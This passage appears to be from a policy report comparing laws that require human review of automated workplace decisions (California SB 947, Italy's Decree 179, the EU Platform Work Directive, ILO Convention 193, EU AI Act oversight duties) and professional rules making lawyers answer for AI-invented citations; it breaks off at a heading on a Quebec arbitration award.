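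The ban excludes two large groups: job applicants, because it covers only discipline and termination, and gig workers, because the law protects only employees. The statute contains no specific exemption for gig workers, although the same article describes one. It doesn't need one because Proposition 22, a ballot measure that California voters passed in 2020, lets app companies that meet certain conditions treat their drivers as independent contractors. If Uber closed California drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, as it did in the Amsterdam case, those drivers would probably have no claim under SB 947.

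### Employers and unions on SB 947

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, and its allies cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing site. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions with no human input. The question covered much more than dismissals, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people are dismissed by software alone.

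In their most vivid example, the unions wrote that algorithmic speed quotas in Amazon's warehouses had forced workers to skip bathroom breaks. The human-review rule would not address this serious complaint. A quota can exhaust people for years without anyone being disciplined, and when a worker is disciplined, the reviewer can corroborate the decision by confirming that the worker missed the quota. California regulates warehouse quotas under a separate law.

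Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the June version of the bill covered low-risk tools, would burden firms of every size and would lead to costly litigation over any mistake. They also complained that it undid compromises made over SB 7. Later amendments addressed much of this criticism, but the objection about size still holds because the signed law has no exemption for small employers. The fear of litigation is less convincing because workers cannot sue for damages, although claims for penalties on the state's behalf could be expensive if courts allow them.

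Employers also argued that the bill would discourage tools that can help reduce bias. A supervisor who dislikes an employee may rate her lower than a consistent scoring tool would. SB 947 allows the employer to corroborate a score with supervisors' evaluations, so the same dislike could still affect the decision. It does not require the evidence to be independent of the person who wants the dismissal.

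Neither side persuaded many legislators to change their votes. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 before the summer amendments and accepted the final version 28 to 10, according to the committee's analysis and *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

### Italy makes the decision void

Italy has gone further with Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179, in force since October 23, 2026, which applies to employers that use AI systems. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy's Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), these employers may not rely solely on automated processing for final decisions to hire somebody, change or end their employment, impose a disciplinary sanction or assess performance. A natural person must make these decisions, with "effective and autonomous" authority.

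Employees cannot consent to anything less, as Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) notes. A decision that breaks the rule, including a dismissal, is void. On request, employees can also have a person explain how far AI influenced the decision and which main criteria the employer considered.

Lawyers and unions agree that having a person sign off on an automated decision will not be enough. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, the decision-maker should be able to understand the information behind the output, weigh it against the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. In a statement reported in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), the rail and transport union FAST Confsal takes the same view and warns employers against hiding behind AI when they make hard choices. Courts have not yet had time to test this reading.

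In the labour-law commentary *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, Dagnino calls the change incremental. Article 22 of the GDPR already covered solely automated dismissals, and its consent exception rarely works in employment because the parties are so unequal. Article 41 mainly removes the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Removing it may become more valuable if the EU adopts the Commission's proposal to loosen that exception, and Dagnino describes the decree as a possible barrier against such changes.

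The large gap is in recruitment, because searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision on hiring, even when it eliminates somebody. Dagnino reports that this wording appeared after the draft had gone to parliament for its opinion, and calls it pragmatic, because firms already screen candidates without human involvement. But rejection has the same effect on a candidate at any stage. Dagnino asks whether an employer could let software cut the field to two people and then have a manager choose between them on an AI recommendation. The text may well allow this, though the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply to the earlier rejections.

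The gap could also extend to dismissals. Dagnino points out that the decree uses two Italian terms, *decisione finale* and *decisione definitiva*, which both translate roughly as "final decision". The ban depends on the first, and an employer might argue that it doesn't cover an automated step before the last one. An employment lawyer interviewed in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) adds that the right to an explanation belongs to the "worker", so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant has it.

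In Italy, Article 42 requires employers to include AI systems that affect the pace or organisation of work, such as those that set shifts and workloads, in their health and safety risk assessments. Employers must consider whether a schedule is likely to exhaust people, though no one has to approve each shift. This comes closer to addressing the unions' complaint about Amazon than anything in SB 947.

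### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose a call centre uses AI to score its agents on call length and customer ratings. The software recommends dismissing an agent whose calls run long, but they run long because another program sends her the customers with the most complicated problems. What happens to her depends on where she works and on what her supervisor does with the recommendation.

| What the supervisor does | California, from July 2027 | Italy, since October 2026 |
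|---|---|---|
| Approves it without opening the file | Unlawful, with a $500 penalty, but SB 947 does not undo the dismissal | Unlawful, and the dismissal is void |
| Confirms that the call times and ratings are correct, then approves | Probably lawful | Uncertain, because the supervisor may have checked the data without really deciding |
| Listens to calls and concludes that the score is misleading | The employer may not use the score, but may dismiss her on other lawful grounds | The supervisor can reject the recommendation, and a dismissal would need a valid reason under ordinary employment law |

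The biggest financial difference is in the first row. Under Italy's general rules on void dismissals, the agent can normally get her job back with pay for the time she lost. In California the penalty does not compensate her, and SB 947 gives her no right to reinstatement. The Labor Commissioner could order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, which might help if she complained quickly.

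Most real disputes will probably look like the second row. The Californian supervisor has done what the statute describes and compared the output with the data behind it. An Italian court would have to ask whether a person with autonomous authority actually made the decision. The supervisor could say she had the power to refuse and saw no reason to. The lawyer in Avvenire advises companies to record who evaluates the case, who decides and how they reach their judgement, and to make sure their contracts with software suppliers give them the information they need for explanations.

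California's SB 947 is broader in one respect. It could still cover the call centre if it used a fixed formula instead of AI, because the bill's definition includes data analytics. Article 41 covers only AI systems as the EU defines them, and Greenberg Traurig distinguishes these from predictable automated systems that cannot adapt or learn. The Italian agent would therefore have to rely on the GDPR and face its contract exception.

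Italy also requires the kind of advance notice that Newsom rejected. The Italian agent's employer must explain to her which parts of her employment the software affects, how it works, what its main parameters are and how accurate it is.

### Platform workers

Both laws give little protection to self-employed delivery riders and drivers. Article 41 binds only employers, and Dagnino contrasts it with other recent Italian measures that also covered businesses hiring contractors. The EU wrote its 2024 Platform Work Directive for the people both laws leave out, and its rules on algorithmic management protect everyone who works through a digital labour platform, whether or not they are employees.

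Article 10 of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who carry out this oversight need the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. SB 947 protects employees who complain, but has no equivalent protection for a reviewer who repeatedly overrides the software. Such protection could have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes to automated results.

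Article 11 then lets the worker challenge a decision. The platform must explain decisions that its automated systems took or supported, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If it closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Because these rights cover decisions that software only supported, they still apply when an employee made the final decision.

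Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. EU directives bind governments, so a driver normally cannot enforce one against a private company until the national law exists. In a country that misses the deadline, the driver has only the GDPR and whatever protection domestic employment law provides.

### ILO Convention No. 193

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Conference in Geneva adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, the first international labour standard to deal specifically with platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for such work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and the United States voted against.

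*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reproduces the convention's three articles on automated systems. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives, before the work begins, about systems that monitor workers, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and consistently with fundamental rights at work, such as freedom of association and protection from discrimination.

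Article 15 provides for human review. Workers can request a written explanation of a decision generated by an automated system if it is significant and harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can request a review, "as appropriate", if the decision withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. A driver who starts receiving fewer trips could therefore get an explanation, but would not clearly have a right to a review.

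For both safeguards, governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this as requiring meaningful human review, in which a person considers the worker's account, examines the facts and can reverse the outcome. In De Stefano's view, running the same data through the same logic again would not count as review. This reading is sensible, but the text also allows a weaker one. Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" three times, and a government might decide that having a supervisor oversee an automated appeals system is enough. The negotiating record may not settle the matter, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed the article in private. De Stefano discloses having assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

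Employers fought these provisions hard. In *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, writing for the employer-side law firm Littler, report an objection that the articles regulate technology, which is arguably outside the ILO's mandate. The objection seems weak where software decides whether somebody gets paid or keeps working, since both are ordinary labour matters however the company decides them.

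The convention binds only countries that ratify it. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens to do so, including EU members, but think the United States is unlikely to. A country that ratifies it must still turn the three articles into national rules, and has considerable freedom in how it does so.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the convention should influence the rules for traditional workplaces too. An office worker whom software marks for dismissal may know as little about the reasons as a driver does, and depend just as much on the income. The article concedes that this similarity does not justify copying every safeguard, because an office worker may already have an appeal procedure or a union. That is a reasonable limit, although the argument for it is stronger for workers in Italy than for a non-union employee in California.

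### Other American laws and current proposals

Besides SB 947, National Law Review lists laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas that restrict automated tools in decisions such as hiring, promotion and termination. Such restrictions do not always require human review. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools and to notify candidates, but an employer that does both can rely on the tool's score without human review.

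The No Robot Bosses Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict employers' reliance on automated systems for work-related decisions. Workers could sue for their actual losses or for statutory damages of up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. The $20,000 maximum is 40 times California's civil penalty. National Law Review reports that the bill has limited support and is unlikely to advance. Legislators in New York and New Jersey are considering bills similar to California's.

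In a December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament recommended a directive that would protect workers well beyond those on platforms. It would require a human to make every decision to hire or dismiss somebody, renew a contract, change pay or impose discipline. The directive would be broader than SB 947 because it includes pay and hiring, and unlike Article 41, it would not be limited to AI. The Commission has planned a wider proposal on working conditions, the Quality Jobs Act, for the end of 2026, and has consulted unions and employers' associations on whether it should cover algorithmic management. The Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to any such proposal, and if it were a directive, governments would then have time to write it into national law.

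## Oversight designed into high-risk AI systems under EU law

The EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it, and a company that uses one to appoint people capable of doing so. California's SB 947 and Italy's Article 41, by contrast, require a person to take part in a decision about a worker. Except for some biometric systems, the AI Act's oversight rules don't require anyone to approve a result before it takes effect. An employer could therefore let a system screen job applicants under a trained person's watch, even if nobody approves each result, though the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions might forbid this.

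If a manager properly reviews every score, the decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software is still high-risk under the AI Act because that classification depends on its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid this classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

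### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

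- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use the override button a provider supplies. The effectiveness of the duty to allow a stop also depends heavily on the deployer. If a bank halts its loan-scoring system, applications pile up until somebody processes them by hand, so a bank that no longer employs people who can do that will be reluctant to halt it.

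The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 25. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because two people comparing the same two similar faces may make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

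The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article sets no qualifications or minimum time per case, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The requirements for authority and support could still matter a good deal. Poland's employment advisers arguably had neither. But many companies seem to expect an easier test. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

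### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. The employment entry covers recruitment, promotion, termination, other decisions affecting the terms of work, monitoring and evaluation of workers, and allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Other entries cover marking students' work, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding eligibility for public benefits. AI in medical devices can qualify as high-risk separately, through product safety law.

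The list of high-risk uses includes few that are specific to the professions. It covers tools that help judges research facts and law, but that entry is limited to courts and alternative dispute resolution, so a law firm's own research tool is not included. The firm's software for assigning work to its lawyers can still be high-risk, because that is a workplace use. A few uses are illegal however closely people supervise them. They include emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

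Article 6(3) allows a system on the list to avoid high-risk classification if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of how it would apply the exception.

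| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for recruiters, who can override the ranking | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Shares out a law firm's cases using lawyers' billing hours and speed of reply | High-risk | It allocates tasks according to individual behaviour |
| Polishes a promotion report after the manager has decided | Exempt | It improves completed human work |
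| Compiles attendance records that staff entered themselves, without scores or flags | Exempt | It only prepares information for managers |
| Suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore it without penalty | Not on the list | It offers optional information and allocates nothing |

These distinctions are sensible, but some exempt tools could still affect who gets a job. The Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If the software misreads a qualification, the applicant won't appear in searches for it, and recruiters won't know to look for her.

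Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception, and no regulator has to approve the decision in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this a notable gap in protection. People may rely too much on a tool that is only meant to support them, yet Article 14 and its warning about automation bias no longer apply once the provider declares the tool exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider those safeguards before claiming the exception.

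The draft guidelines narrow the gap somewhat. The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly and would not treat a specific recommendation about a case as preparation. It would also assess linked tools together, so that a vendor could not split a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. But the guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the consultation on them ran until July 23, 2026, and that the final guidelines are due by the end of the year.

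The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output, so a fixed formula that adds up late arrivals would probably fall outside the Act. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, yet Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system is unlikely to meet this definition. If they are right, a company's scores could fall under the GDPR's ban even though the company has no obligations under Article 14.

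### A bank buys a promotion-scoring tool

Suppose a vendor sells an AI tool that scores employees' readiness for promotion from their appraisals, sales and training records. A bank uses it to shortlist candidates from 400 staff. AI used for promotion decisions is on the high-risk list, and the tool profiles people, so the vendor cannot claim an exception. Once the duties apply, the two companies will divide them roughly as follows.

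| | Vendor (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in controls or specifies steps for the bank to take | Appoints competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Information | Documents the tool's limits and expected accuracy, including for particular groups | Tells workers' representatives and affected staff before using it, and tells staff when it helps make decisions about them |
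| Data | Looks for bias in the system and corrects it | Checks that any data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Monitoring | Follows the tool's performance after sale | Follows the instructions, watches for risks, and suspends the tool and alerts the vendor and authorities if necessary |
| Records | Designs the tool to keep logs | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

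Under Article 26, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the general duty to monitor the system. Those rules exist mainly to keep banks financially sound, so they may do little to reveal, for example, whether a promotion score is unfair to part-time staff. The bank must still appoint competent overseers.

If the overseer has too little time, it can be unclear which company is responsible. The vendor might put a warning about automation bias on every screen, and the bank might then give one trained manager four hours to review all 400 scores, or 36 seconds each. If she confirms every score, the vendor can point to its warning and the bank to her training certificate. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer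 controls the workload. They argue that "necessary competence, training and support" in Article 26 should include measures against the bias. This reading is plausible and a court may accept it, but Article 26 never uses the term "automation bias".

The companies may also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which the provider treats a system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails. Selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer at the bank could reasonably doubt that such small numbers prove anything. She could also see discrimination in a result that passes, since the provider's threshold does not replace EU discrimination law.

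It can even be unclear which company is the provider. The Commission places software that gives employees feedback on voluntary training courses outside the high-risk list. If the bank bought such a tool and used its results to decide promotions, it would change the tool's purpose and could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The same could happen with a general-purpose chatbot. However, under the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor would also be responsible if its sales material promoted high-risk uses that its terms of service forbade. A bank and a chatbot company could therefore each argue that the other is the provider.

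The bank must tell an employee who misses out on promotion that it used the system, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 entitles her to have somebody reconsider her score. The GDPR may help her more. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank can comply with both articles and still make solely automated decisions, because the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the outcome follows from the score. If the bank promotes almost everybody who scores above 80 and almost nobody who scores below, its decisions may still count as solely automated, even with a well-trained overseer who has a working override button.

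### What an effective overseer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access). She also needs self-control, which exhaustion can take away, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues treat all four as necessary, so a knowledgeable overseer with full authority will still fail if she is too tired to concentrate or doesn't care.

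Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions fairly well, through the override, the stop procedure, the overseer's authority and the rules on understanding and training. They are weaker on self-control. Awareness of automation bias may help a little, and "necessary support" could include enough time and rest, though the text doesn't mention either. Neither article addresses the overseer's motives. A manager at the bank may learn that overriding scores annoys her boss. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the two articles don't protect her from being punished for it.

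Dull work can also reduce motivation. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. A workshop with twelve people can't show which method catches more errors, but their experience suggests that requiring overseers to check everything could wear them down.

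The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, emphasises organisation more. At the bank, the manager would correct individual scores in real time, while an analyst would compare a year of scores and have the vendor retrain the tool if it had drifted. A third layer, compliance, could be an officer with the power to enforce legal and contractual duties. The Act contains parts of all three layers, since Article 26 requires monitoring as well as an overseer, but it doesn't require separate people for them, so a small firm could give all three jobs to the manager who wanted the software.

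The framework also distinguishes three levels of success. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. The second is error detection, and the most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify a level, and the choice greatly affects what a vendor has to build. An alarm and a stop button might be enough for handover, but for error detection the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from the score.

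The two papers agree on much, but they are not independent, because Langer and Feit co-wrote both. Neither shows that following its advice will help an organisation catch more errors.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, when the purpose must be to reduce it. A provider may conclude that a paragraph in the manual is enough, but that would not remove causes such as tiredness, workload, screen design and the social environment. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, courts should require measures that make the bias less likely.

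Proving a breach would be hard even on that reading. A manager who accepts one wrong score may have been biased, or may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. To tell which, investigators would need many decisions and a way to know the right answers, and right answers hardly exist for a question such as who deserves promotion. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check time stamps for suspiciously fast approvals. The experts would need the bank's logs, which Article 26 requires the bank to keep for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. If a bank that promotes people once a year chose the minimum, it would delete one round's logs before the next began.

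A vendor that fears liability could also overcorrect by filling its screens with warnings about the score, and managers might then reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people sometimes distrust algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate, and that the Act doesn't mention this opposite bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to address this through harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to support EU laws. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. They want the oversight standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases, so that providers would have to update their methods as the evidence changed. Ideally, they would have it cover deployers too. The standard could include a checklist of causes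 of bias and their remedies or, in the most demanding version, require a test of each oversight arrangement.

The checklist seems more realistic, since Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone will want to impose the cost of testing every system. But research on the bias is unsettled, so two companies could cite different studies to justify opposite designs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds it hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A standard could at least require things an inspector can check, such as a limit on cases per hour or a regular batch of cases with known errors.

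### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including the bank's, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment, the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

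According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the legislators thought justified. Pala (2026), reporting on the Council's vote, adds that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators were ready.

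The amendment left the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It also kept the duty to register systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), although the Commission had tried to remove it, according to the legal site Mondaq. Providers can now submit less information, but regulators will still be able to find out who has claimed the exemption. The amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in using AI. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they must take measures to support it. Article 26 will still require the overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" training, but not until December 2027.

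Some systems will be exempt for longer. A vendor that lawfully put a model of its tool on the market before the duties apply can keep selling identical copies without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The bank could therefore buy an old model in 2028 and receive none of the new safeguards. This gives vendors a reason to rush products out and then leave them unchanged. It might also discourage a vendor from redesigning a poor oversight screen, if the redesign counted as a significant change.

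The amendment has not satisfied critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU has only postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems. The amendment also leaves all the gaps that Laux and Ruschemeier identified, and workers must wait another 16 months for the protection the Act does offer. The delay is easier to defend if the EU uses it to produce a good standard on oversight, since without one many vendors would probably have settled for a warning and a button.

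The standard is well behind schedule. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards under the Act in May 2023, and legislators were still citing the delay in July 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14 in the meantime. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply from December 2027 even if the standard isn't ready. Each vendor would then have to persuade regulators that its own version of oversight is effective.

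## Lawyers and other professionals who must answer for AI-assisted work

Courts and regulators hold lawyers personally responsible for the work they sign, and can fine or suspend a lawyer who signs a false statement that AI wrote and nobody checked. Lawyers risk more than a manager who oversees a promotion-scoring tool under the EU AI Act, because the manager's role requires no licence that a regulator could take away.

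Professionals who use AI may face a duty to check its output, a duty to disclose that they used it, or a non-delegation rule, which bars them from handing it their professional judgement. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether her client should accept a settlement, confirms that every case in the answer is real, tells the client that she used AI, and passes on the advice without forming her own view. She has checked and disclosed, but she has also delegated her judgement. Another lawyer might work out the whole argument himself but copy one wrong citation from a chatbot, which breaches the duty to check but not the non-delegation rule.

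### A junior nobody can discipline

English solicitors remain accountable for work that other people draft under their supervision. *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, applies the same principle to software. AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor who uses it is responsible for the result.

The American Bar Association had reached much the same position in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512. The association is a voluntary body and its opinions are advisory, but most states base their conduct rules on its models. The opinion applied existing duties on competence, confidentiality, candour, supervision and fees without adding new ones, and made the amount of checking required depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who had tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate would not necessarily have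 to read the rest.

Supervising a chatbot is only partly like supervising a junior lawyer. A junior who invents a case may lose her career, so she has her own reason to check her work. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, guidance revised in June 2026, relies on juniors having that motive. It expects supervisors to discuss work directly with those who do it, and advises juniors to be open about needing help. A lawyer can ask a chatbot whether it is sure, but the chatbot faces no penalty for being wrong. Penalties can therefore deter only the person who signs, which leads some critics to call that person a scapegoat. A later section discusses this objection.

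### Invented citations

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, explained at length the duty to check in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Mike Singh Sethi, a California immigration lawyer, had signed a brief in an asylum case that cited two non-existent cases and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments. The firm said it had banned them from using AI and told them to check their citations, but Sethi and his colleague William Rounds did not normally check the citations themselves.

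Sethi then told the court that the false citations were typographical errors and offered two real cases instead, neither of which supported what the brief had claimed. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months and imposed monetary sanctions. It added that an early admission and apology might have earned them a lighter penalty.

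According to the order, lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a bad brief, however they produced it. By signing, a lawyer attests to having reviewed the filing and takes responsibility for its accuracy, so the firm's ban on AI was no defence. The signer must also read the cited cases. Looking them up in a database would expose an invented case, but not a real one that is irrelevant to the argument, and the court thought such errors might be more dangerous in the long run. It cited tests from 2024 in which two leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. The court accepted that these rates may have fallen since. But a lawyer who finds nothing wrong in 50 briefs will be tempted to stop checking.

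Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch these errors either. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. In a Mississippi fee dispute, both sides cited cases that AI had made up. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Penalties vary considerably. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for an AI-drafted brief she had not verified, although she too had not been forthcoming. Supervisors can also be liable for a colleague's work. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to oversee another lawyer at his firm, and calls this rare.

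The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v Haringey*, in which the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations together in 2025. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. According to a warning notice from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the court held that lawyers are personally responsible for verifying what they submit, whatever tools they used. It also said that a judge who finds false citations will probably need to refer the lawyer to the regulator. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal.

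No complete count exists of court cases involving material that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, which held several hundred cases from around the world by late 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves and had no professional licence at risk. The database also cannot include invented material that nobody noticed, so it is a poor guide to how often lawyers file it.

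### California's SB 574

California has now written many of these duties into a statute. Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, after it passed its final votes in both houses without opposition, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers who use generative AI:

- may not delegate the practice of law to it
- may not enter confidential information into a system that unauthorised people can access
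- must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors
- must disclose their use of it to the court for all documents they submit.

A separate provision bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified, whether or not it came from AI. This is stricter than the general duty to take reasonable steps. The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that an earlier version required lawyers to have "read and verified" each citation, but legislators removed the word "read". A California appeal court held in 2025 that lawyers must read the authorities they cite, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that ruling, so a lawyer would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that finding the case in a database is now enough.

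The citation rule also has a grace period. Courts generally cannot impose sanctions under that section if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the document within 21 days of formal notice. This sensibly encourages quick corrections, but a careless lawyer may face no sanction the first time an opponent catches her. SB 574 adds no penalties for lawyers. When Reed Smith (2026) described the January version, it expected courts and the State Bar, which disciplines California's lawyers, to enforce it through their existing powers.

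The duty to disclose may be less useful than it looks. It has no minimum threshold, so a lawyer who used AI only to tidy the grammar of a motion would apparently have to tell the court. If most lawyers use AI for something, judges will see the same notice on most documents and learn little about which ones to examine. The law does not require lawyers to notify clients in the same way, and they need only consider disclosing AI use in content they provide to the public.

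The law places no requirements on judges. One version of the bill would have required them to disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. Legislators dropped that requirement, even though the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), cited carelessness by "lawyers and judges" as a reason for concern. The signed law only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit one of its standards.

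California already had guidance on lawyers' use of AI before the statute, as Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* points out. The State Bar had told lawyers that they could not delegate their professional judgement to AI, and its ethics committee had proposed rule changes, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*. Senator Thomas Umberg, the statute's author, described it as codifying safeguards, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)*. For most careful lawyers, the biggest practical change will probably be the disclosure requirement.

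Arbitrators, whom parties appoint to settle a dispute outside court, face a stricter rule. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record, they must tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. Reed Smith noted that the January version would have stopped arbitrations based in California from using an AI arbitrator offered by the American Arbitration Association. The signed text sets no penalty for an arbitrator who breaks the rule and does not specify what should happen to the award. Legislators also removed a clause that would have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of their awards.

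### An award annulled in Quebec

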